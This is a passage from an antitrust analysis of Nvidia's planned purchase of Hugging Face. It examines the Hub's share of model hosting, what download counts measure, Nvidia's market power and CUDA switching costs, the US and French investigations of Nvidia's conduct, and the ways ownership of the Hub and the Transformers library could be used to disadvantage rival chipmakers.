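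The alternatives each replace part of what Hugging Face offers:

- GitHub has the programmers and the discussions, but it rejects ordinary files larger than 100 megabytes, far too small for most language models.
- Kaggle, Google's site for data scientists, hosts public and private models. It absorbed another hub, TensorFlow Hub, in 2023, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025).
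- Ollama combines a catalogue with a program for running models on one's own computer, mostly in compressed versions.
- Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer catalogues of selected models to run on their own clouds. These suit a company that already rents computers there better than a student who wants the files.

Smaller hubs also exist. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) started with 15 hubs and chose five that met its technical criteria: Hugging Face, ModelScope, OpenCSG, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub. Those criteria were for a security study, so the other ten are not necessarily poor substitutes for Hugging Face.

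Some investors assume that developers can leave Hugging Face. Michael Monaghan, a partner at Founder ETFs, told Axios that keeping the platform neutral between chips "retains the developers" (*Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*, 2026). He may be right, but he did not estimate how many would leave if it were not neutral, or how quickly, and a quality test depends on those numbers.

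### What the studies of the Hub measured

Researchers have studied the Hub closely in the past two years, but they have almost always compared its models and publishers with one another. This leaves the Hub's share of model hosting unknown.

Longpre and colleagues, four of whom work at Hugging Face, had the best data because they used the company's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. For many results they also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps fetching models that nobody uses.

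The researchers found that power among model developers spread out and then began to concentrate again. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads. The share held by companies of all kinds fell from about 70% to 37% by 2025, while the share held by unaffiliated individuals rose from 17% to 39%. Concentration then rose as DeepSeek and Qwen together took 14% of recent downloads. The researchers measured concentration partly with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all market shares, which competition authorities also use in merger cases. On the researchers' scale, it runs from near 0 to 1 for a monopoly. But these were developers' shares of downloads on the Hub, and the Hub itself could have no rivals even if many developers compete on it.

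Hugging Face's widely repeated claim that the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6% of downloads is probably a mistake. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* repeats it. The four people who wrote Hugging Face's report also worked on the study by Longpre and colleagues, which gives the same figure for a sample of 2,875 models. The team built that sample from the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks.

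Downloads from Hugging Face are highly concentrated. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* found that the top 100 models had 53.4% of the downloads among the 3,000 most downloaded models on 9 July 2026. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* attributes 80% of all downloads to 50 publishers. It also reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters made up 92% of downloads among those publishers' models of known size. In principle, these 50 publishers could affect most of the Hub's downloads by publishing elsewhere, so the Hub looks less secure than one would expect from its 18 million users.

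Results also depend heavily on what researchers choose to count. The share of downloads going to Chinese models is a good example:

| Source | What it counts | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Models of all kinds created from August 2024 to August 2025, with repeat downloads removed | 17.1% |
| Hugging Face | Downloads over "the past year", as of March 2026 | 41% |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 prominent language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% |

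The 56% is 1.15 billion downloads out of 2.04 billion. Repackaged models probably explain much of the gap. If a volunteer compresses a Qwen model and uploads the result, its downloads appear to be credited to the volunteer, not Alibaba, in the 17.1% figure. Lambert and Brand mainly track the laboratories' own releases, so the laboratories' shares are larger. Hugging Face does not explain how it calculated its 41%.

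### What a download count leaves out

The Hub counts a "download" when it receives a request for one of certain files, often a small settings file. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that even requests for information about the file count. A program that checks every morning whether its copy of a model is up to date can therefore add a download a day without fetching the model's parameters. Software Mansion's documentation page *Function* describes a command that increases the download counter for the company's own models, perhaps because their files would otherwise not be counted.

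theCUBE Research estimates that all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small and rather old model used in text search, was downloaded about 1.55 billion times in seven months of 2026. That is 86 downloads for each of the Hub's 18 million users, so machines must account for nearly all of them. Friedman's 3,000 models had about 2.8 billion downloads in total, apparently over 30 days, the period the Hub normally displays. Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion downloads in five years after removing repeats.

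Download counts can also be too low. A cloud company may download a model once, keep the copy and answer millions of requests with it. Heavy downloading does not guarantee heavy use, either. Meta's Llama models ranked second in total downloads in March 2026, but they had dropped out of OpenRouter's monthly top ten by August 2025. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) adds that a model can have many downloads without appearing in any public application. Lambert and Brand still consider downloads a good guide to broad trends, which seems fair, though the Llama figures are a reason for caution about any single model family.

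These counts don't measure whether the user had another source, which is their most important omission for a competition case. A billion requests from test programs could move to a mirror within a week if somebody changed a setting. A researcher who compares ten models on the Hub and downloads one adds very little to the total, but may have had nowhere else to compare them.

### Who depends on the Hub, and for what

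Small laboratories probably depend on Hugging Face most. The laboratory with the Portuguese claims model has no audience of its own, cannot spend $800,000 on bandwidth and has perhaps six weeks to get noticed. Uploading the model to Kaggle as well would cost almost nothing, but would bring few of the same users. Large laboratories depend on Hugging Face less. Alibaba and Google have their own hubs, and Meta or OpenAI could host files themselves and expect people to come. If they left, they would lose some convenience and users, and the Hub would suffer too. Qwen had 942 million downloads by March 2026, while Lambert and Brand credit Nvidia's own models with 30.7 million since August 2025.

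For companies that deploy models, the dependence is mostly temporary. The Lisbon insurer needs the Hub while it chooses a model and downloads the files. If its servers download the model again whenever they restart, a slower Hub would cause problems immediately, but an engineer could fix that by saving a local copy. Companies with private repositories would find it harder to leave, but they would pay to move only once, and a large company could probably afford it.

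AMD and Google can design and sell accelerators without the Hub, so it is not an essential facility for them. But they need new models to run well on their chips soon after release, which depends more on the Transformers library than on the Hub. The Hub also has some influence, since a filter introduced in June 2026 shows users only the models that fit a chip they select (Hugging Face, 2026). Transformers is open source, so AMD could legally publish its own version, but it would have to keep up with every new model and persuade developers to switch.

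AMD's largest customers, such as Meta and Microsoft, employ engineers who can adapt models themselves. Google sells TPUs largely through its own cloud, with its own software and catalogue, so it probably needs Hugging Face less than AMD does. The Hub's download figures also exaggerate its importance to chipmakers, because most downloads are of very small models, many of which run on an ordinary processor. The customers most likely to depend on Hugging Face are therefore those who run larger open models and rely on whatever works without extra engineering. Nobody has published an estimate of their share of spending on accelerators.

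## Nvidia's position in AI chips and the investigation of its conduct

The second premise is that Nvidia dominates the market for accelerators. The usual evidence is a market share of about 90%. US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) took that figure from a November 2025 Bloomberg article and used it in a letter to Huang in March. The figure covers high-end GPUs for data centres, so it leaves out Google's TPUs and the chips that Amazon and others design for themselves, which do much of the same work.

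Nvidia's share of all accelerators depends on how many TPUs and custom chips companies install. Suppose customers buy 100 high-end GPUs, 90 of them from Nvidia, and companies install 30 TPUs and custom chips in the same period. Nvidia then has 90% of the high-end GPUs but 69% of all accelerators (90 out of 130). Its share of all accelerators would be 60% with 50 TPUs and custom chips, and 50% with 80.

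A court would also have to decide whether to count the TPUs that Google uses itself. An appeals court faced a similar problem in 1945 with the aluminium maker Alcoa, whose share was over 90%, about 64% or about 33%, depending on whether the court counted recycled aluminium and the metal Alcoa used in its own factories. Judge Learned Hand chose the highest figure and wrote that 90% was enough for a monopoly, 60 or 64% was doubtful and 33% was certainly not enough. Nvidia's share could be high enough for a monopoly or fall in the doubtful range, though in a merger case even 60% would be a strong market position.

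Nvidia's sales are better documented than its market share. On 17 November it reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, twice as much as a year earlier. According to Xinhua, data-centre products, which include networking equipment as well as chips, made up about 93% of revenue, and net income was $65.3 billion. A profit of 56 cents on each dollar of sales is consistent with little competition, but also with a better product sold during a shortage.

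### What it costs to leave CUDA

CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs, is free, but Nvidia makes it only for its own chips. Warren and Blumenthal argue that CUDA makes it difficult to switch to another chipmaker.

Most AI developers never write CUDA code. They describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which passes each operation to a short program called a kernel that carries it out on the chip. Engineers have spent almost twenty years writing and tuning kernels in CUDA. PyTorch also supports ROCm, AMD's equivalent of CUDA, so an ordinary model often runs on AMD's chips with few changes. Moving to AMD takes more work when a company has written special kernels for speed, or when AMD's version of a kernel is slower or gives slightly different results. Engineers then have to rewrite the code, tune it and test everything again.

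This example uses invented numbers to illustrate what switching from Nvidia might cost. A company spends $100 million a year on Nvidia's chips, and a rival offers equivalent ones for 20% less. Moving the company's software would take 30 engineers one year, at $400,000 each. The software would then run 10% slower, so the company would need to buy about 11% more chips to do the same work.

| | Company spending $100 million | Company spending $10 billion |
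|---|---|---|
| Saving on price | $20 million | $2,000 million |
| Extra chips | $8.9 million | $889 million |
| Engineers, first year | $12 million | $12 million |
| First-year result | $0.9 million loss | $1,099 million gain |

The smaller company would start to save money overall in the second year, but it would have to trust the rival to keep its prices low and its software up to date. Many managers wouldn't take that risk for $11 million a year. The larger company would probably need more than 30 engineers, but it could hire a thousand and still save money. CUDA therefore protects Nvidia much better against losing medium-sized customers than against losing very large ones. AI systems that write code may be reducing the engineering cost for everybody.

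Huang has a different explanation for why customers stay. The senators quote him as saying in 2024 that "even when the competitor's chips are free, it's not cheap enough". This could be true if a data centre has a fixed supply of electricity, because a slow chip takes up power that a faster one could use to serve more customers, and the lost sales may exceed the price of the faster chip. Staying for that reason would mean Nvidia has the better product, and winning customers that way is legal under competition law. If customers stay because they can't afford to rewrite their software, CUDA is a barrier to entry for competitors, but it is also legal to create such a barrier by making good software.

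### Rivals with large orders

Nvidia's largest buyers have been moving some of their business to other chip suppliers. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs over several years and to develop another 10 gigawatts of custom chips with Broadcom. (The industry measures very large orders by the power the chips consume.) The same month, Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs, which Google develops with Broadcom. AMD now says its hardware is technically better than Nvidia's.

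These were commitments for future years, and some may shrink. The AMD agreement also shows how hard it was for a weaker competitor to win a customer from Nvidia. AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each if the project met certain targets.

Warren and Blumenthal acknowledge that competition is stronger in inference than in training. This weakens the premise where it matters most for Hugging Face, since most people who download an open-weight model want to run it. Huang said in May that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei, according to a CNBC article reposted by Ubiratã Online, a Brazilian site. But US export restrictions caused much of that loss, so it is poor evidence of how Nvidia would fare where customers can choose freely.

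The same article gave Nvidia's quarterly revenue as $81.62 billion. Two quarters later, it was 42% higher. AMD and other competitors have therefore not yet taken enough business to make Nvidia's sales fall, though Nvidia's share could still be shrinking if the whole market is growing faster. In 2024, The Information suggested that a technology company's dominance is often fading by the time regulators act, and listed challengers that might weaken Nvidia's, including Groq, whose founder now works for Nvidia.

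The second premise seems sound for customers that buy ready-made GPUs and have few engineers to spare. It is weaker for the handful of companies that can order custom chips, and those companies account for much of the spending.

### Four kinds of market power and its misuse

Reports about Nvidia's conduct use several easily confused legal ideas. In these invented examples, the buyer is the cloud company that rents computers to the Lisbon insurer.

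- Monopoly power is the ability to control prices or exclude competition. Nvidia raises its prices by 20%, and the cloud company orders as many GPUs as before because its customers' software needs them.
- Tying means refusing to sell one product unless the customer also takes another. Nvidia will supply 10,000 GPUs only if the cloud company buys its network switches too.
- A loyalty penalty is worse treatment for dealing with a competitor. The cloud company orders 1,000 chips from AMD, and Nvidia postpones its next delivery from March to September.
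- Leveraging means using power in one market to gain an advantage in another. Nvidia alters its software so that its GPUs run slowly with other companies' switches, and the cloud company changes suppliers although no contract obliges it to.

Tying is a common way to leverage power, but the department would have to show that GPUs and switches are separate products. Nvidia sells some of its GPUs in racks of 72 with the connections built in, so it could argue that a rack is a single machine. If the department relied on leveraging alone, it would have to prove a dangerous probability that Nvidia would monopolise the second market as well. The Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that an unfair advantage in that market is not enough.

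### The investigation from 2024 to October 2026

No court or competition authority has found that Nvidia did any of the things alleged in this investigation. Most of the allegations come from unnamed sources in news reports, some of whom work for Nvidia's competitors or customers.

The first detailed accounts appeared in August 2024, when The Information reported that the Justice Department was looking into competitors' complaints. According to the Associated Press's *The government is reportedly investigating Nvidia for anticompetitive practices* (2024), the complaints included an allegation that Nvidia had threatened to punish customers who also bought from its rivals. Reuters' *US launches antitrust probe into Nvidia over sales practices, The Information reports* adds that officials were asking whether Nvidia had pressed cloud companies to buy several of its products. Punishing customers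 for buying from rivals would be a loyalty penalty, and pressing them to buy several products might be tying.

Another part of the evidence was weaker than the headlines implied, because it consisted of customers' fears, which may have been mistaken. Capital Brief's *Nvidia faces US DOJ probe over complaints from rivals* says that employees of some customers feared Nvidia would charge them more, or sell them fewer chips, if they also bought from AMD. During a shortage, though, a supplier wouldn't need to threaten customers to make them afraid, because they know somebody has to wait. Jonathan Ross told the Wall Street Journal in early 2024 that customers worried Nvidia would delay their orders if it learned they were talking to a competitor, but he had an obvious interest in saying so because he then ran Groq, a rival chipmaker.

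Nvidia replied that it "wins on merit" and obeys all laws, and offered to give regulators any information they needed. Ten progressive groups had written to the department that week to support an investigation, calling Nvidia "the world's chip gatekeeper".

In September, Bloomberg reported that the department had subpoenaed Nvidia and other companies. Nvidia denied that it had been subpoenaed, but its denial, which AFP quoted, did not cover the other companies, so the department could still have sent demands to them. King and Nylen (2024) wrote in *Nvidia slapped with subpoena as legal challenges mount* that officials were concerned that Nvidia made it harder to switch suppliers and penalised buyers that did not use its AI chips exclusively. The department's San Francisco office was leading the investigation.

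The investigation continued after the change of president in January 2025. That July, Trump said he had briefly considered breaking up Nvidia to increase competition but had dropped the idea, according to Sims in *Trump briefly considered breaking up Nvidia to spur competition, then backed off*. 鲍 regards the investigation as routine work by the department's staff, which often takes years and continues from one administration to the next.

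The most specific allegation appeared in an October 2026 Reuters report, which said officials were examining whether Nvidia had offered customers more of its scarce chips on condition that they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. The Groq processors are presumably the inference chips that Nvidia developed with Groq's technology and announced in March. If Nvidia set such a condition, it would be using its strongest product to gain customers for newer ones, which is tying and possibly leveraging. Nvidia declined to comment on the report.

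There are also innocent reasons why customers who buy more equipment might get more GPUs. They may have ordered earlier, or have a finished building with power while others are waiting for an electrical transformer. Nvidia's allocation records could help separate these explanations. If two customers ordered the same number of GPUs in the same month and both had a site ready, but only the one that bought switches got its full order, that would be evidence that Nvidia favored customers who bought its switches. A salesperson's email linking the two purchases would be stronger evidence.

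Nvidia also finances some of its customers. LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) warns that Nvidia could face an antitrust lawsuit over its arrangements to help smaller cloud companies buy its chips. Such financing could increase competition among cloud companies, but it could also make the smaller ones reluctant to buy from AMD. The terms therefore matter more than the fact that Nvidia lends or invests.

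### Run:ai, SchedMD and Groq

Run:ai, one of the smaller companies in Nvidia's earlier deals, makes software that lets several jobs share the same GPUs, so a customer can do more work with fewer chips. A chip seller that owns such software could have a reason to hold it back, or to make it work best with its own hardware, which helps explain the officials' interest in these deals.

SchedMD resembles Hugging Face more closely. Its scheduling software, Slurm, is also open source and runs on Frontier, a US government supercomputer that uses AMD's GPUs. Nvidia bought SchedMD in December 2025 and promised to keep the software open. 鲍 reports that AI specialists worried about access to the software, some of which supports work related to national security. 鲍 also describes the department's review, but no case of Nvidia restricting anyone.

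Groq designed chips for inference and competed directly with Nvidia. On 24 December 2025 the two companies announced that Nvidia would license Groq's chip technology, and Groq's president, Sunny Madra, moved to Nvidia along with Ross and other employees. Most reports value the deal at $20 billion, but Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives $17 billion without explaining the difference.

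Nvidia did not notify the authorities of this deal as a merger, and it may not have had to. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act applies to purchases of shares and assets. An exclusive licence can count as an asset, because only the buyer may then use the technology. A non-exclusive licence normally doesn't, because the owner can still use the technology and license it to others. Hiring people doesn't count either, because they are free to leave. A company could therefore take a non-exclusive licence and recruit the engineers who understand the technology, and neither step on its own would require notification.

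Under a federal rule that Warren and Blumenthal quote, the authorities disregard any arrangement that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding" notification and look at its substance. That purpose is difficult to prove. Stanciuc points out that a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control of a company, so the department would have to show that the arrangement still worked as a merger.

In September 2026 the New York Times reported that the department had opened an investigation of the deal shortly after it was announced. The newspaper said the department could fine Nvidia but was unlikely to try to undo the deal. According to Techzine's *U.S. investigates Nvidia’s acqui-hire of Groq*, Bloomberg reported that the Groq questions had become part of the wider conduct investigation earlier in the year and that civil penalties were possible.

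The maximum fine for failing to notify is a little over $53,000 a day. If Nvidia had been in breach for the 259 days from the announcement until the New York Times article appeared on 9 September, it would have owed at most about $14 million. That is less than 0.1% of the price and about 16 minutes of Nvidia's current revenue. Such a fine would matter mainly as a warning to other companies that use the same kind of deal.

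Nvidia called the Groq deal "a prime example of the American system working as designed". Stanciuc observes that this defends the result without explaining why the deal was structured as it was. But Nvidia can point out that Groq still exists. According to PYMNTS's *US Justice Department Examines Nvidia’s $17 Billion Groq Deal* (2026), Groq announced a $350 million funding round in August, in which Nvidia planned to invest.

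Groq's survival does not mean that it still competes with Nvidia, however. Senators Warren and Blumenthal cite a report that OpenAI had been considering Groq's chips and that the talks ended after Groq's deal with Nvidia. OpenAI later agreed to buy 3 gigawatts of inference capacity from Nvidia. It might have chosen Nvidia anyway, so this doesn't prove that Groq lost the order because of the deal. The senators also mention Enfabrica, a maker of chip connections. In September 2025, Nvidia paid more than $900 million to license Enfabrica's technology and hire its chief executive.

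Stan reported on 28 October that Nvidia was discussing a takeover of Reflection AI, or a larger investment in it. Reflection makes open models, and Nvidia already owns part of it. If Nvidia bought both Reflection and Hugging Face, laboratories that publish on the Hub would rely on a competitor with a much larger AI model business than Nvidia has now.

### The French investigation

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, began investigating Nvidia before the United States did, raiding the company's offices in September 2023. In June 2024 it published an opinion on competition in generative AI. The opinion discusses the industry's dependence on CUDA as part of the risk of abuse by chip suppliers, according to heise online's *France wants to take action against Nvidia's AI dominance*.

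On 9 July 2026 Umberto Berkani, who heads investigations at the French competition authority, told reporters that the Nvidia case was nearing its end, according to Reuters' *French competition authority's Nvidia probe nearing end*. His department then has to decide whether to close the case or issue a statement of objections, a formal document that sets out the suspected offences. If it issues one, Nvidia can respond before the authority's board rules, according to GDN Online. Neither a closure nor a statement of objections had become public by early December.

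A French decision could be useful to the Justice Department, although it would not bind an American judge and European law is stricter than US law about how dominant companies may behave. A statement of objections would show which complaints had held up after three years of investigation using Nvidia's own documents, whereas the American allegations remain mostly anonymous.

### How far past conduct is a guide to Hugging Face

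The two American inquiries need some of the same evidence. Sales records showing how many customers switched to AMD when Nvidia's prices rose would help define the accelerator market in either case. The department could use them in the merger review even if they contained no evidence of improper behaviour by Nvidia.

Evidence of how Nvidia treats customers would be harder to apply to the Hub. Even if Nvidia had delayed chips to punish customers for buying from AMD, it would need a different method at Hugging Face, where punishment would be easier to detect and avoid. Chips are scarce, and only Nvidia and the customer may know why an order is late. By contrast, anyone can copy an open-weight model, and programmers can read the code of Transformers and see which changes Hugging Face has rejected.

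Nvidia's treatment of SchedMD would be a closer comparison, because Slurm is also open software that competitors' customers use. If Nvidia began taking longer to accept AMD's fixes to Slurm than its own, the department would have an example of the conduct it fears at Hugging Face. A good record would be less informative, since Nvidia has owned SchedMD for only a year and has been under investigation the whole time.

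## Whether Nvidia could and would use Hugging Face against rivals

Nvidia's past conduct is at best a hint of how it would treat Hugging Face. A more direct test of the third premise is whether owning the Hub and its libraries would give Nvidia both the ability and the incentive to weaken rivals. Under its *Merger assessment guidelines*, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) also considers whether weakening those rivals would substantially lessen competition, since a company can hurt a competitor without much effect on the market as a whole.

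### Foreclosure and two related harms

Full foreclosure means refusing to supply a rival at all, as Nvidia would if it removed AMD's pages from the Hub and deleted the code for AMD's chips from Transformers. Partial foreclosure means charging the rival more or supplying something worse. An example would be Hugging Face starting to take three months instead of three days to accept AMD's fixes.

*Guideline 5* of the US Department of Justice's 2023 merger guidelines covers both whether a merged company could limit rivals' access to products they use to compete and whether it would. Its examples include less reliable access, delayed features and software that works less well with a rival's product. Officials assess the overall risk and don't have to predict which method the company would choose. AMD doesn't have to be a Hugging Face customer for the guideline to apply, because it also covers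 complements, which are products that make a rival's own product more valuable. Hugging Face's Transformers library is a complement to AMD's chips.

Self-preferencing is when a platform's owner treats its own products better than competitors' products. If the Hub's search put Nvidia's models at the top, Alibaba would keep its pages and files, but fewer people would find them. This can amount to foreclosure if hardly anyone looks below the first few results, but it can also be as harmless as a supermarket putting its own biscuits at eye level.

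A platform owner can also harm rivals by misusing their confidential data, even if their access stays as good as before. Guideline 5 covers, for example, a distributor that learns of planned improvements, or a company that learns of a rival's plans while discussing how to make their products work together. The rival may then stop sharing information, or decide that a new product isn't worth developing if a competitor will see it first.

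### How well rival chips work today

Detecting a future bias requires knowing how Hugging Face treats other chips now. Hartford, the creator of Dolphin, told Forlini that Hugging Face has had "a natural bias for Nvidia due to its overwhelming popularity". He expects Nvidia's ownership to make that bias deliberate.

The published test results show no such bias against AMD's main data-centre chips. In the summer of 2026 Hugging Face tested 24 models in Transformers on AMD's new MI455X, and about 99.5% of the tests passed. In its daily tests the pass rate was 99.4% on AMD's older MI300 and 99.1% on Nvidia's A10.

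These differences are too small to mean much, and the A10 is a modest chip from 2021. The tests also check whether the software runs correctly, not how fast it runs. More importantly, the MI455X reached 99.5% only after Hugging Face and AMD had worked together to stabilise a fast method for one of the main operations in language models, add support for audio and video, and fix mismatches in the models' outputs. A hostile owner could stop this kind of work. Hugging Face planned to add the MI455X to its daily tests and publish more kernels tuned for AMD, so its progress on both would be an early sign of whether its priorities had changed.

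Hugging Face's *Optimum documentation* lists packages for Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, Intel's products and a chip from the start-up FuriosaAI, as well as Nvidia's products. The quality of support varies. As of October 2025, Hugging Face natively supported three families of AMD data-centre GPUs. It had not validated the others but expected most features to work on them. Transformers detects Intel's Gaudi accelerators automatically, but some of the model code is not optimised for them, according to Hugging Face's *Intel Gaudi*. Hugging Face's own staff write a separate package that helps with this, and they released a new version, *optimum-habana 1.21.0* (2026), on 16 April.

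Nvidia's popularity sometimes helps its rivals. In Hugging Face's sample code for AMD's GPUs, the programmer selects a device called "cuda". PyTorch kept Nvidia's name for this setting so that programs written for Nvidia's chips could run on AMD's without changes.

### Slower support for rival chips

MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* predicts that hardware neutrality will be the central issue in the merger reviews. A lack of neutrality would do the most direct damage in the Transformers library.

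When a laboratory finishes a model with a new design, somebody has to write code for it and submit that code to the maintainers of Transformers, who review, test and publish it. The model may then work immediately on Nvidia's chips, while a few operations fail or run slowly on AMD's. An engineer at AMD or Hugging Face writes a fix, which also needs a maintainer's approval.

Nvidia could slow Hugging Face's work on AMD support by moving engineers to other projects, dropping AMD's machines from the daily tests or leaving AMD's fixes in the queue. It wouldn't need to order anyone to harm AMD. For example, a manager could cut the team working on AMD support from six people to two and truthfully call it a budget decision.

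AMD would suffer mainly among customers without engineers to make the repairs themselves. Interest in a new model lasts about six weeks on average, so a three-week delay would use up half that time. Intel is probably more exposed, because Hugging Face writes the Gaudi package and Intel has fewer accelerator customers who might help maintain it. Google and Amazon could do more of the work themselves.

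Such delays are fairly easy to detect because Transformers is developed in public. AMD could compare how long its fixes and Nvidia's take to be accepted. Proving the cause would be harder, since AMD's fixes might be larger or need more testing. The most useful comparison would be between similar fixes from before and after Nvidia took over.

### Default settings, search and routing

Suppose the Lisbon insurer opens the page of the Portuguese claims model. It finds a few lines of code to copy and a button for renting a machine. The code might select a compressed version of the model that only Nvidia's newest chips run at full speed, and the button might lead to a machine with those chips. If everything works, the insurer has no reason to look for an alternative. Hugging Face could keep the AMD option but place it two clicks further away.

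If Hugging Face's default settings favored Nvidia's chips, AMD and the cloud companies that rent out AMD's chips would lose business. They could easily document the defaults, which anyone can see. But most users already have Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia could argue, perhaps correctly, that it had chosen the most convenient setting for most people.

The order of search results matters more to model makers. A small laboratory with no other audience would suffer most if its models dropped to the second page. Outsiders could record the results every day and compare them with the public download counts. If Nvidia's models rose in the results on the day the deal closed, with no earlier increase in downloads, the likely explanation would be that Hugging Face had changed the ranking. If Hugging Face tailored the results to each user, researchers would need many test accounts to detect such a change.

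Forlini points out that Nvidia could advertise its own models on the Hub. It gives these models away, so the benefit would be indirect. Developers who start from an Nvidia model may copy its design and its tools, which Nvidia has good reason to tune for its own chips. Alibaba and other laboratories would lose some attention. The analyst Zeus Kerravala thinks Nvidia needs many successful models and doesn't need any particular one to win (*Nvidia’s Hugging Face deal is a bet on open models*, SiliconANGLE, 2026). That makes favoring its own models less tempting for Nvidia than for a company that earns its living from models, at least until Nvidia buys such a company.

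Hugging Face also routes inference requests. A developer sends a request to one address, and Hugging Face passes it to an outside company that runs the model. According to Ship or Skip's *Hugging Face Inference Providers Hub vs NVIDIA Agent Toolkit*, a page on a tool-comparison site, the system connects 12 providers and chooses among them automatically by cost or speed.

A small change in the rule for choosing a provider could redirect a lot of traffic. Suppose a provider with AMD's chips charges 50 cents per million tokens (word fragments), and one with Nvidia's chips charges 52. If the rule picks the cheapest provider, the first gets every request. If the rule instead treated prices within 5% of each other as equal and then chose a "preferred partner", the second could get them all. The first provider would notice the loss but not know the reason. A developer could send the same requests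 directly to both providers to check whether the automatic choice was the best one, but only Hugging Face would have the complete records.

### What Nvidia could learn from private data

As the owner of the Hub, Nvidia could presumably gain technical access to companies' private repositories, although Hugging Face's contracts and privacy law would limit what it may do. If a cloud company uploaded a model prepared for AMD's chips, Nvidia's sales staff could infer from the file names alone that this customer was thinking of switching. In 2024, some of Nvidia's customers reportedly feared that Nvidia would find out they were considering a switch.

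Rival chipmakers have a similar problem. If AMD wants its next chip to work with Transformers on the day of release, Hugging Face's engineers need to see the chip or its specifications beforehand. After the purchase, those engineers would work for an Nvidia subsidiary, so AMD would have to share its plans with its main competitor's staff or accept late support. Either choice could hurt AMD, even if Nvidia never misused the information.

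Chhabra raises a milder version of this concern, that Nvidia would see early which models are becoming popular. But download counts are public, so Nvidia's advantage would be in more detailed data, such as which companies download what.

Outsiders would have almost no chance of detecting the misuse of private data. Hugging Face's access logs could show who had opened a repository, but someone independent would need to be able to read them. In the announcement, Huang promised that developers would keep their choice of models, frameworks, clouds, inference providers and chips, but he made no promise about search rankings or private data.

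### Comparing the gains with the losses

In its simplest form, the incentive test compares two amounts. Foreclosure pays if:

extra chip sales × profit margin on chips > profit lost on the Hub

Take an extreme case in which foreclosure drives away every paying customer and Hugging Face loses all of its roughly $150 million in annual revenue. This overstates the loss of current profit, because Hugging Face would also save some costs. If Nvidia keeps 75 cents of each dollar of chip sales after paying for production, its gross margin is 75%, and it needs this much in extra sales to break even:

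$150 million ÷ 0.75 = $200 million

At its latest quarterly rate, Nvidia's revenue is about $463 billion a year, so $200 million is about 0.04% of its annual sales.

The 75% margin is an assumption, but the result hardly depends on it. At 60%, the break-even amount would be $250 million. Nvidia's profits also make 75% look reasonable. TechSpot's *Nvidia closes in on $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026) gives net income of $59.7 billion on revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter that Nvidia reported in August, or 62% after all costs and taxes, though investment gains may have raised that figure.

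Nvidia could also profit without selling any more chips. If weaker competition let it raise its prices by about 0.03%, it would earn another $150 million a year on its existing sales.

Hugging Face's managers might object to losing customers, but under Guideline 5, officials assume that a company tries to maximise its total profit rather than one division's. The Hub's current owners have differing interests. Google, Amazon, AMD, Intel, Qualcomm and IBM invested alongside Nvidia in Hugging Face's 2023 funding round, according to TechSpot, and several of them make competing accelerators. Their minority stakes probably gave them little control, but once they sell, Nvidia will be the only chipmaker with influence over the Hub.

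### What the calculation leaves out

Foreclosure looks almost free in this calculation, partly because it counts one year of Hugging Face's revenue as Nvidia's only possible loss. If foreclosure destroyed the whole $11.9 billion that the stockholders are to receive, Nvidia would need about $15.9 billion in extra chip sales to make up for it, which is 3.4% of its annual revenue and 80 times the first estimate. This second estimate could be too high, because Nvidia may be paying partly for the chance to steer developers towards its chips.

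The extra sales are also harder to get than the formula suggests, because an AMD customer who is unhappy with Transformers can switch to other software and keep the AMD chips. Hugging Face then loses a user and Nvidia gains nothing. Suppose customers who rely on Transformers spend $4 billion a year (an invented figure) on AMD's accelerators. Nvidia would have to win 5% of that spending to get its $200 million. If only one in ten unhappy customers switched chips and the rest switched software, half of these AMD customers would have to become unhappy enough to switch.

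Foreclosure could also reduce demand for Nvidia's chips by damaging the market for open models. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital Management, told Axios that about 70% of Nvidia's revenue comes from seven companies: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI. On his estimate, all other customers spend about $139 billion a year, and many need open-weight models because they don't make their own. If distrust of the Hub slowed the spread of open models and cut this spending by just 0.15%, Nvidia would lose about $209 million in sales, more than the extra sales in the first calculation. Nobody can predict an effect that small. Nvidia's sales are so large that a tiny change in demand, in either direction, would be larger than everything Hugging Face earns.

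The harm to Nvidia from losing users' trust is the hardest to estimate. Kerravala argues that Nvidia paid for trust and reach, and that both would "evaporate the moment the platform tilts". He may be right, but the department's policy is to give little weight to claims about reputation that lack objective analysis. Nvidia could try to provide such analysis, for instance by showing how many users left when Hugging Face last raised a price or tightened a limit. It would also have to explain why users would leave over something they could not detect, such as a sales team reading private data.

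Since the arithmetic doesn't settle the matter, internal documents could be decisive. Officials consider it strong evidence if a company's planning papers describe ways to limit rivals' access, but they give less weight to the absence of such papers. Nvidia's staff presumably had to justify the $12.93 billion price to the board. Their forecast would support the department's case if it counted on customers moving from AMD to Nvidia because of the Hub, and Nvidia's case if it counted on growth in open models generally.

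Officials also look at what a company did after earlier acquisitions. AllMind reports that users worried about Nvidia's purchase of SchedMD because Nvidia had bought Bright Computing in 2022, another maker of software for large computer systems. This summary is machine-written and describes fears about Nvidia's intentions, so it is only a lead for investigators.

### Copying the code and selling more chips

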